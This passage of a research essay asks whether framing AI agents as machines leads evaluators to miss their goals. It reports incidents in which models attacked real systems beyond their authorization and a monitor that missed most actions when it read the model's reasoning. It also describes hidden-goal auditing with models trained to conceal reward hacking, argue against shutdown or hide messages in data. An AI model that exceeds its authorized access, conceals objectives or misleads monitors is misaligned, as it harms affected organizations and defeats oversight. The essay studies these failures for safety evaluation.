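A machine framing could lead someone reading the server log to treat the permission error and the password as unrelated events, a fault followed by an odd recovery. Together, they are evidence that the agent persisted. The machine video that Chen and colleagues used didn't seem to make viewers careless, so the main danger is probably that a reader notices everything but misclassifies it. A second reader who hasn't seen the briefing or the first reader's notes can catch this, unless everyone at the company thinks of the agent as a script.

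Fixed scoring rules help for a similar reason. Graders asked whether the agent "really wanted" to delete the backup may answer from their opinions about machines. They should give the same answer under either briefing if they are asked instead whether, after the system refused permission, the agent used a password that nobody had given it. But whoever writes the rules could build the framing into every score, for example by offering only "software fault" and "user error" as options.

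AI systems now do much of this reading and grading. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. No team of people could read that many, so if descriptions affect AI graders, they could bias far more evaluations than a single human reader could.

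The assessment gives some evidence that an AI grader's verdict can depend on the account it reads alongside the actions. Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the model's written reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

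This case shows that a grader can see the same actions and reach a very different verdict because of the accompanying text. It didn't test machine framing, because the account came from the model under evaluation and concerned whether the harm was real, rather than whether the model was a program or an agent. A direct test would give an AI grader the server log many times with each of the two briefings and count how often its verdict changed.

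Hiding the reasoning from every grader would not be safe. In another of the incidents, involving an internal research model, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model hadn't described the harm in its reasoning. Grading each transcript with and without the reasoning, and having a person examine the disagreements, would protect against both failures.

### Explaining the result

Anthropic had at first explained the incidents differently. In each exercise, the models had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of information. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, Anthropic judged the incidents it had found by then "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model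 alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) On this account, the models attacked real systems largely because they believed those systems were part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behavior reflected two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

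The configuration mistake explains how the models could reach real systems. It fully explains why they attacked those systems only if they would have stopped on learning that the systems were real. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts, replaying them from points near the harmful actions and measuring how often each model kept going:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Kept going without the change | Kept going with it |
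|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next action | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Signs that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
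| Claude Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

When there were signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, yet it acted as often as before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it attacked only because it believed its target was simulated. Its beliefs still had some effect. When Anthropic added a line stating that a host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. It seems to have needed much stronger evidence to stop than to continue.

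Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was a real company, so believing it was in a simulation can't explain its behavior. It apparently assumed that it had permission, since it mostly stopped when the transcript made clear that it didn't. That assumption was also a mistaken belief, which makes the July explanation look partly right. Anthropic nonetheless called the behavior reckless because the model rarely checked, questioning whether it was authorized in only 1.5% of replays.

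Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the model's output during the incident had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task. Follow-up questions were less informative because the answers depended on the wording. For example, the model admitted possible harm about twice as often when the question included a promise to keep its answer private. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak evidence of unexpressed doubts, but those tools can produce false explanations.

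These methods are limited because AI graders classified most of the results, and because the edited replays still contained the model's earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, since a grader that is generally too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions about equally.

There is little sign that a machine framing caused the July mistake, though the prediction would have more support if it had. In its July account, Anthropic freely attributed beliefs to the models and mistakenly trusted their own descriptions of those beliefs. The company says that wanting to disclose the incidents quickly limited its analysis. It also reported in July that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing a real system, so it hadn't overlooked the awkward evidence.

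The case shows why a machine framing could be dangerous at this stage. When evaluators find a fault in the equipment, it can seem to them to explain everything, and those who expect machines to fail this way have less reason to keep looking. The replays were valuable because they tested what the models would have done without the supposed cause.

The incidents also show a problem with asking only whether a system has a hidden goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. An evaluator who looked only for a hidden goal could have correctly reported that there was none and still missed how far the models would go to complete the assigned task.

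### Writing the report

A report's wording can leave out a finding even when everyone involved has understood it. "A permission error occurred, and a backup was later lost" accurately describes the server log, but a manager who reads only that sentence wouldn't know that the agent had looked for another way in. A report can avoid this by first describing what the agent did, under which conditions and how often, and then separately giving the explanation and any rival explanations that the tests didn't rule out. A second reader can check that the summary still includes the behavior that mattered.

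*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns about the opposite mistake. Even experts use intentional language for AI systems, which can beg the question by implying the understanding or agency that is in dispute. The word "malfunction" can beg the same question by implying that the system lacks them. Freire and colleagues use the term *agentic tool* for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, without assuming that it has humanlike intentions or motivations. With similar vocabulary, an evaluator could report that the agent pursued the deletion of the backup without claiming that it wanted anything.

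### The case that researchers see too many intentions

Some researchers think the greater danger is false alarms. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticize research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but the researchers hadn't established how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded another chimpanzee's signs and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them.

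Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. One study of AI systems playing chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might just have been bad moves. In another, models gave wrong answers after researchers told them to, which may only show that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also imagine telling a model to recommend dessert A and then telling it that dessert B is better. Nobody would worry if the model wavered, but when a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, researchers may report that it is resisting shutdown.

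If Summerfield and colleagues are right, some evaluators are already inclined to see goals that aren't there, and describing the system as a machine could make them more accurate. Their critique shows that many studies can't rule out more ordinary explanations, which leaves the truth about those systems unknown, but it doesn't measure how often researchers are wrong. They say the methods are too weak for strong claims either way, so an evaluator can't cite the critique as evidence that a particular agent has no hidden goal.

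They also answer several objections they expect from other researchers. One is that a single alarming example is enough when the worst case is serious. They reply that one example can't reveal a tendency. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of wrong calls would show which. This is a good reply to claims about how often models scheme. But one well-documented case can show that a behavior is possible, which may be all an evaluator needs to know before giving an agent access to the backups.

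Another objection is that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that researchers should assess the evidence without bias, however bad the consequences might be. That seems right for deciding what to believe, but evaluators also recommend what to do. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an agent has a dangerous goal, they can advise against giving it access without reporting that it has one.

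Some researchers argue that models' written reasoning plainly reveals scheming. Summerfield and colleagues call such reasoning suggestive but warn against taking it literally. Anthropic's change of mind supports this warning, although in that case the written reasoning had made the models look better, not worse. Distrusting what models write about themselves can therefore prevent misses as well as false alarms.

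Summerfield and colleagues' reply to a final objection looks weaker after the 2026 incidents. Critics might say that scheming can be part of following instructions, so the contrast between the two is false. The reply is that this kind of scheming is much less worrying than a model forming malign goals of its own. Summerfield and colleagues add elsewhere that people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. But the models in the incidents harmed real organizations without ever abandoning their assigned task, and a reminder of the task's limits lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns.

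Most of what Summerfield and colleagues recommend would reduce both kinds of error. Control conditions and pre-registration (publishing the planned analysis in advance) make evaluators specify what would count as evidence for or against a goal. Adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, makes it harder for either side to leave out the other's hypothesis.

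Their advice to avoid unduly mentalistic language is less certain to help. It could make evaluators more careful about evidence, or it could act as a mild machine description, so that they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real goals. Audits of systems with planted goals could show which happens, because researchers can count both kinds of error.

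## Choosing systems whose goals are known well enough to score the evaluators

The fourth premise is that a machine framing makes evaluators overlook goals the system has. Researchers can't test this with a log that nobody can explain. If the two evaluators disagreed about the server-cleaning agent, their briefings might well be the cause, but the disagreement wouldn't show which evaluator was wrong.

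Researchers need evidence of a system's goals that doesn't depend on the evaluators' impressions, such as its training, its behavior when researchers change its circumstances, or its internal activity. If they treated the majority opinion as correct, and most people in the field thought of language models as programs, evaluators who overlooked a goal because of this view would be scored as correct. Asking more evaluators wouldn't fix this.

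### Goals and habits

An answer key also needs a rule for what counts as a goal. Psychologists who study animal learning have used one for decades. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, they call an action goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in whether it causes its outcome and to changes in the outcome's value. A rat's lever-pressing for food meets the second condition if the rat presses less once it no longer wants the food. A *habit* is an action that a cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

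*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of this test for AI agents. Researchers would reward an agent for its responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then make the reward worthless, either by telling the agent it no longer has value or by setting it to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. A copy that kept responding would be acting out of habit.

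For the server-cleaning agent, researchers could change the delete command so that it moves backups to another disk. An agent with the goal of getting rid of backups should then try to delete them from that disk, while an agent with a habit of deleting would run the command and move on. It is harder to change how much the agent values the outcome. If the agent had its own reasons for deleting the backups, telling it that nobody needs them gone would make no difference, and researchers who took its persistence for a habit would themselves miss a goal.

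Both tests have had problems in studies of people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers who don't fully devalue an outcome will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem with the test that changes what an action causes, which could lead researchers to mistake habits for goal-directed actions. Using both tests would be safer than relying on either one.

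### Planted goals

The most direct way to know that a system has a goal is to train the goal into it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and then trained it further to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, and the fourth team's failure counts as a miss.

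Four teams are far too few for comparing two briefings, and a team can't investigate the same model again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviors, two ways of instilling the behavior and two ways of training the model not to admit it. The models learned their behavior either from conversations that displayed it or from invented documents about a fictional model that had it.

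The investigator, an AI agent, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. A framing experiment that planted all its goals in one way might find an effect that would disappear if they were planted another way.

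Difficulty also varied by behavior. Using chat alone, the investigator identified the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If almost all evaluators find a goal, framing the system as a machine is unlikely to make many of them miss it, so the most informative systems are those whose goals evaluators find about half the time.

AuditBench is less useful for measuring false alarms, because its scoring doesn't penalize an investigator for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so a guess that matches nothing they planted could still be true. Researchers who plant a goal know that the system has it, but they can't conclude that it has no others. They can partly avoid this problem by asking evaluators about one specified goal and including systems that lack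 it.

A bigger problem is that most of the 14 behaviors aren't obviously goals. Going by their descriptions, five seem to aim at an outcome:

| Planted behavior | Outcome it could serve | Passed Kane and colleagues' check |
|---|---|---|
| Steers conversations toward emotional attachment | The user becomes attached | Yes |
| Withholds information that might help users harm animals | Fewer animals come to harm | Yes |
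| Subtly favors Russia in policy discussions | Russia's interests advance | No |
| Subtly promotes itself | People think better of the model | No |
| Hides AI-welfare messages in synthetic data | The messages reach whatever uses the data | No |

The other nine look more like habits. These models flatter users, get more upbeat as a conversation goes on, defend the dignity of inanimate objects, agree with users' mistakes, invent citations about AI safety, give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, express skepticism about AI regulation, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, or present hardcoded answers as complete solutions. The line between habits and goals is debatable. Hardcoding answers, for example, could serve a goal of appearing to succeed. And a model trained on sample conversations to build emotional bonds may only have learned to say affectionate things. To find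 out, researchers would have to see whether it changes tactics when affection puts the user off.

The last column of the table comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They checked smaller versions of 13 of these models, based on Qwen3-14B, against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and more often than the original Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points.

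Only seven of the 13 passed, including only two of the five that look most like goals. An evaluator who finds no loyalty to Russia in a model that rarely shows it has not clearly made a mistake. The larger Llama versions may be better, since all of them showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama did, but that standard is easier to meet. A framing experiment would need to check that each model shows its planted goal before using that goal to score evaluators.

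Kane and colleagues also trained five pairs of models that come closer to what such an experiment needs. In each pair, one model misbehaves only when its instructions indicate that nobody will review its responses, while the other always behaves well. One of the five hidden behaviors, arguing against plans to shut down or replace AI systems, could well be a goal. In one training example for this behavior, a company is about to cancel an AI documentation tool that costs $95,000 a year, and the assistant argues that doing the work by hand would cost about $180,000.

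The researchers tried ten ways of getting each model to reveal its behavior, with 100 responses to each, and couldn't tell the models in each pair apart. They succeeded when they trained a small share of each model's parameters, often 5%, on blatant examples of the behavior, because models that already had the hidden behavior picked it up faster. This checks the answer key without relying on anyone's reading of a log, but it detects a tendency and can't establish that the tendency serves a goal.

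Planting a behavior can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. The models' scores for chat quality fell to 85.7% of the original model's, and those for the naturalness of their written reasoning fell to 46.7%. An evaluator who reads such a model's output and reports a malfunction would be partly right. If only the systems with planted goals are damaged, evaluators could identify them by their clumsy writing without noticing a goal. The systems without the goal should therefore go through a similar amount of training.

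### Moving the coin

Researchers can also infer a system's goal by changing its circumstances and seeing which behavior stays the same. The classic example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

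Moving the coin ruled out the goal of getting the coin, but not the goal of reaching the wall. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept going.

| Possible explanation | Prediction when the coin moves | Prediction when the wall is permeable | Fits what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | No |
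| It wants to reach the end wall | Ignores the coin | Stops at the wall or returns to it | No |
| It wants to go as far right as possible | Ignores the coin | Continues through the wall | Yes |
| It follows a rule of running and jumping to the right | Ignores the coin | Continues through the wall | Yes |

The last two explanations are still open, and only one of them involves a goal. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how hard it can be to separate them. An agent trained on the original task got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A policy that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. That would show that the agent adjusts somewhat to its circumstances, but it would not be much evidence of a goal.

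Langosco and colleagues use a formal test to distinguish the two kinds of explanation. It is the comparison of "agents" with "devices" that Orseau and colleagues developed from Dennett's stances. If both are equally likely at the outset, then for an observed path τ,

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over possible goals, and p_device(τ) is the probability averaged over policies that pursue no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location scored 0.9999, so it counted as goal-directed despite going to the wrong place. A policy that got stuck when its starting point changed scored 0.07. The researchers didn't calculate this for CoinRun, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

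CoinRun also offers a way to make matched systems. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found it wherever it was. Researchers could therefore train one agent that seeks coins and another that only runs right, and both would behave much the same on ordinary levels. Evaluators who saw only those levels could not tell the agents apart, so missing the first agent's goal would count against them only if they had also seen a level with the coin in the middle.

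### Evidence from inside the system

Internal evidence needs checking against behavior, even though it can seem more direct. In the CoinRun agent, one part of the network, the critic, estimated how much reward each situation would lead to, and another part chose the actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall. Anyone who read only those values would have concluded that the agent's goal was to be at the wall, but when the wall was permeable, the agent didn't stay there.

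*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the grid-world study with the distracting key, combined both kinds of evidence. The researchers had told the model to reach a goal square, so they knew its assigned goal. They trained classifiers on the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of the grid as the model represented it. The best classifier correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares.

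The researchers then compared the model's moves with this map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the decoded map were accurate. An agent that makes such moves may be wrong about where things are but still be trying to reach the goal. An answer key based only on success would count some of those runs as evidence that the goal was absent.

However, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%), the opposite of what we would expect if the map was guiding them. The researchers suspect that they lost information by reducing a blurry map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as right.

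Their attempts to change the model's behavior by replacing its internal activity were also inconclusive. The replacement affected the model's choice of action only when they made it in every layer at once. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions from which they had decoded the maps, had no effect. The model may therefore contain the information in these maps without using it in that form.

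*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence of this kind. It studies a network, with no planning built in, that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets without getting any of them stuck. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, from which direction the player would next step onto it, if at all, and which way a box would next leave it. Together these predictions usually formed a connected route, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before moving.

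The researchers then tried to change the plan. Each classifier had learned a direction, w, in the network's internal activity that stood for a prediction such as "the player will never step here". Adding it to the activity g at a given square,

g′ = g + w,

should make the network plan as if the prediction were true. They designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the network took the short route. An intervention counted as successful only if the network solved the level by the long one.

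| Success rate by network layer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results show that the plans help cause the behavior, much as injecting a planned rhyme into Claude changed the line it wrote. They also suggest that the network has a goal as well as a routine, because it still got the boxes onto the targets after the researchers changed its route. But researchers can't tell from a plan exactly what the goal is. The network might be pursuing something else that always accompanied the targets in training, as the right-hand wall accompanied the coin, and researchers would need to separate the two to find out.

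The method may be hard to use on the systems that evaluators care about. The Sokoban network stores information about each square at the matching position in its layers, so the researchers knew where to look. A language model cleaning a server has no such layout. For now, internal evidence seems most useful for checking goals that researchers have planted or identified by changing conditions.

### Controls that only look purposeful

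An experiment also needs controls, systems that lack the goal, and their logs should look as purposeful as those of the systems that have it. If every control stopped at the first permission error, evaluators could get a perfect score by treating persistence as proof of a goal.

One suitable control is a script that runs the delete command, searches old files for a password if the command fails, and tries again up to four times. Its log would suggest as much determination as the agent's. But if researchers moved the backups to another disk, the script would keep running the delete command on the original folder, which would now be empty.

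Another possible control is a model trained to reproduce the commands in the goal-driven agent's logs, so that it searches for a password because that is what comes next in such a log. But imitation can teach the goal too. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behavior from sample conversations. Researchers would have to test each imitator under changed conditions and could use it as a control only if it failed to adjust, since adjusting would mean they had accidentally trained it to have a goal.

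A third control would help identify evaluators who notice a goal but attribute it to the wrong party. In this control, the user has asked the agent to delete the backups. The agent pursues the deletion as persistently as the other agents do but has no objective beyond its instructions, so an evaluator who reports a hidden goal has raised a false alarm.

All these logs should match those of the goal-driven agent in success rate and length. An agent that pursues a goal will tend to succeed more often and try more things, and evaluators might notice those differences without thinking about goals. The CoinRun result suggests that close matching is possible, since a crude random policy came within four percentage points of a trained agent. Adjusting the script until its overall success rate matches would be better than selecting individual logs that match. If the script usually fails, selecting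 logs would pair its luckiest runs with the agent's worst ones.

Evaluators can detect a goal only if the logs of a system that has it differ from the logs of one that doesn't. Each log should therefore include at least one change of circumstances to which the two systems respond differently. Researchers could check this by giving the logs to readers who know the purpose of the change. If even those readers can't tell the systems apart, evaluators are justified in missing the goal, and the miss shouldn't count as under-attribution.

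### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that an answer key of this kind can't be objective. Their main reason is that a goal has no fixed level of detail. A mouse heading for cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and someone can always add another condition that the behavior so far doesn't rule out. On their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a particular model of an agent fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

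They don't think looking inside the system solves the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse that finds cheese is only aware of looking for something yellow. In a supporting experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance.

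The experiment is weaker than the philosophical argument. It shows that two kinds of classifier couldn't identify a task from the raw weights of many separate networks. Bush and colleagues instead examined the activity of a single network while it was playing, and could predict and change what it did next. Different networks may well encode goals differently, but researchers can still study one network closely.

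The point about detail is harder to answer. In CoinRun, for example, the agent might still have wanted to go right, to get away from its starting point or to do nothing in particular, even after two tests. But researchers can compare framings without finding the one true description of a goal, as long as they ask a question they can settle in advance, such as whether the agent finds another way to remove the backups after the delete command stops working. An evaluator who answers that the agent wants to "free up space" is wrong only if the tests have already ruled that out.

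The rule from animal learning has worked in this way. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes it as fruitful despite long disagreement about what goal-directed action is. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to treating such measures as practical tools, provided researchers make their assumptions clear. They propose watching systems under varying constraints in realistic simulations, which in practice is close to moving the coin.

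An agreed criterion can therefore be good enough to compare two framings even if it is somewhat arbitrary, because both groups of evaluators read the same logs and researchers score them against the same key. A thermometer that reads two degrees high can still show which of two rooms is warmer. But mistakes in the key don't always affect both groups equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the key lists 50 systems as having a goal and 10 of them don't:

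| | Goal attributed to the 40 that have it | Goal attributed to the 10 that don't | Misses according to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional framing | 32 | 3 | 15 |
| Machine framing | 32 | 1 | 17 |

The machine framing only prevented two false alarms here, yet the key records two extra misses. A faulty key can therefore produce the predicted result even when the framing has made evaluators more accurate. An error rate of one in five is plausible, given that six of 13 AuditBench models failed Kane and colleagues' check.

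## Running the experiment and reading its results

Once researchers have systems whose goals they know, they can write a different briefing for each group of evaluators, which is harder than it seems. They can then give every group the same logs and count the goals each group misses.

### Three briefings with the same facts

The two briefings in the server example would spoil the experiment. "An agent pursuing an objective" gives away that the system has an objective, which is what evaluators are supposed to work out. "A program that outputs likely next steps" contains a hint about how developers trained the system. Better briefings would give the same facts in different words:

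| Framing | Briefing |
|---|---|
| Machine | This system is a program. At each step, its input is the log so far and its output is a command, which the server executes. |
| Neutral | At each step, this system receives the log so far and produces a command, which the server executes. |
| Intentional | This system is an agent. At each step, it reads the log so far and decides on a command, which the server executes. |

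The neutral group matters because the intentional framing alone could produce the entire gap between the other two groups. Similarly, the companion video produced most of the gap in the experiment on language models.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had to match texts in this way to test whether humanlike wording changes what the public thinks of AI. They edited published articles based on whether a verb mainly describes human activity and whether the AI or the people using it perform the action. For example, they paired "AI is crafting content" with "AI is being used to produce content".

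Edits like these can also change the facts. One version of an article said recommendation systems strongly influence what people buy, while the other said companies use the systems to do so. This difference probably matters little in an opinion survey. But if a briefing said a company used the server agent to delete files, evaluators would learn that the company wanted the files deleted, and they might stop looking for a goal of the agent's own.

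Hou and colleagues compared answers from 718 people and found that the wording made little difference. The evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. None of the measures concerned a system's goals, but the result suggests that changing the wording of a short briefing may be too weak to have an effect. Researchers could strengthen the framing without adding facts by repeating it throughout the task. For example, the software that displays the log could label each command an "output" for one group and a "decision" for another.

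*A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that automatically generates different framings of a robot's behavior, but doesn't test it on participants. A simulated wheeled robot runs an errand, such as going to a shelf in a bookshop. A language model explains the robot's behavior in mentalistic terms (beliefs and intentions), teleological terms (goals and functions) or mechanistic terms (coordinates and motor commands). The behavior is meant to stay the same, so differences in what viewers think should come from the explanation.

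The sample dialogues show how hard it is to hold the facts constant. When a user sends the robot to the wellness bookshelf, only the mentalistic explanation mentions the bookshelf, while the mechanistic one is a motor command. In another scene, the supposedly mechanistic robot answers a question with "My goal is to arrive at the current target location". The mentalistic robot describes the bed it is heading for as a cozy spot to rest and recharge, a motive unrelated to its instructions. Researchers running an experiment on logs would be safer writing the text themselves and checking it line by line.

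### What the evaluators do

The procedure could run as follows:

1. Researchers assign each evaluator at random to the machine, neutral or intentional briefing. They do this separately within each company, so that no company's staff all get the same one.
2. Each evaluator reads logs from 20 systems in random order. Ten of the systems have a planted goal and ten don't. The logs are the same under all three briefings.
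3. After each log, evaluators say whether the system has an objective beyond the task its user gave it, what that objective is, and whether they are guessing, fairly sure or very sure.
4. They also predict what the system will do after a particular change, such as the delete command starting to move backups to another disk.
5. At the end of the session, evaluators see some of the logs again, from both kinds of system, with a specific goal named. They say whether the system has that goal.
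6. Last, they rate how much agency and experience the systems have, and write down what they think the study was about.

Each evaluator sees only one briefing because anyone who read two would quickly guess what the researchers were testing. The named goals come at the end because showing them earlier would give evaluators ideas about the remaining logs. They help distinguish two ways a machine framing could cause misses. If evaluators overlook a goal on their own but recognize it once someone names it, they probably never considered it, and a checklist of possible goals might be enough to help them. If they still reject it, the framing has more likely affected how they weigh the evidence.

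Asking evaluators which objective a system has shows whether they said yes for the right reason. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar check on AI "overseers", language models that review another model's work. When the overseers rejected a recommendation with a planted error, they named the actual error 98.1% of the time. Scorers who don't know which briefing an evaluator read could likewise check whether the evaluator named the system's actual objective.

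The predictions are probably the most informative answers. An evaluator who dislikes applying the word "objective" to a program might answer no, and still predict that the agent will look for the backups on the other disk. That answer would count as a missed goal even though the evaluator had recognized the goal well enough to predict the behavior. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends talk of goals on similar grounds. It argues that someone who works out from the first half of a run what an agent is trying to achieve can forecast the second half far better. Researchers can score the predictions against what each system usually does when they make the change and run it many times.

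Predictions also don't depend on what evaluators believe about their own thinking. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, describe a study that asked people which of Dennett's stances they had taken toward a remote-controlled chair. They object that answering requires introspection, which is notoriously unreliable, and some knowledge of Dennett's terms.

### Separating caution from blindness

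If evaluators given the machine briefing miss more goals, they might have become worse at telling which systems have goals, or they might be just as good at it but want more evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two explanations.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains signal detection theory. In this experiment, each log gives an evaluator some impression of how goal-driven the system is, and the evaluator says it has a goal if that impression is strong enough. Systems with a goal give a stronger impression on average, but some systems without one also look purposeful, so evaluators make errors wherever they set the threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. Evaluators can reduce both only by getting better at telling the two kinds of system apart.

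A *hit* is saying yes to a system that has a goal, so the hit rate is 100% minus the miss rate. The two measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.30) = −0.52. The first measure, d′, is how far apart the two kinds of system seem to evaluators. It is zero if evaluators can't tell the two kinds apart. The second, c, is where they set the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to language models' decisions to act, notes that a positive c is conservative. In this experiment, that means evaluators are reluctant to say that a system has a goal.

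Here is an invented result for the neutral briefing, with three results that the machine briefing might produce:

| Briefing | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Errors if half the systems have a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 30% |
| Machine, result A | 55% | 18% | 1.04 | 0.39 | 31.5% |
| Machine, result B | 55% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 37.5% |
| Machine, result C | 70% | 18% | 1.44 | 0.20 | 24% |

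In result A, evaluators have become more cautious. They miss 45% of goals instead of 30%, but they also raise far fewer false alarms, and d′ has hardly changed. This supports the prediction that a machine framing leads evaluators to overlook goals, though it doesn't show that they have become worse at reading logs.

Result B supports the prediction more strongly. Evaluators miss as many goals as in A, but false alarms stay at 30% instead of falling. The rise in c comes entirely from the lost hits, so it doesn't show that evaluators are also more cautious. Since A and B have the same hit rate, researchers who tested only systems with goals couldn't tell the two results apart.

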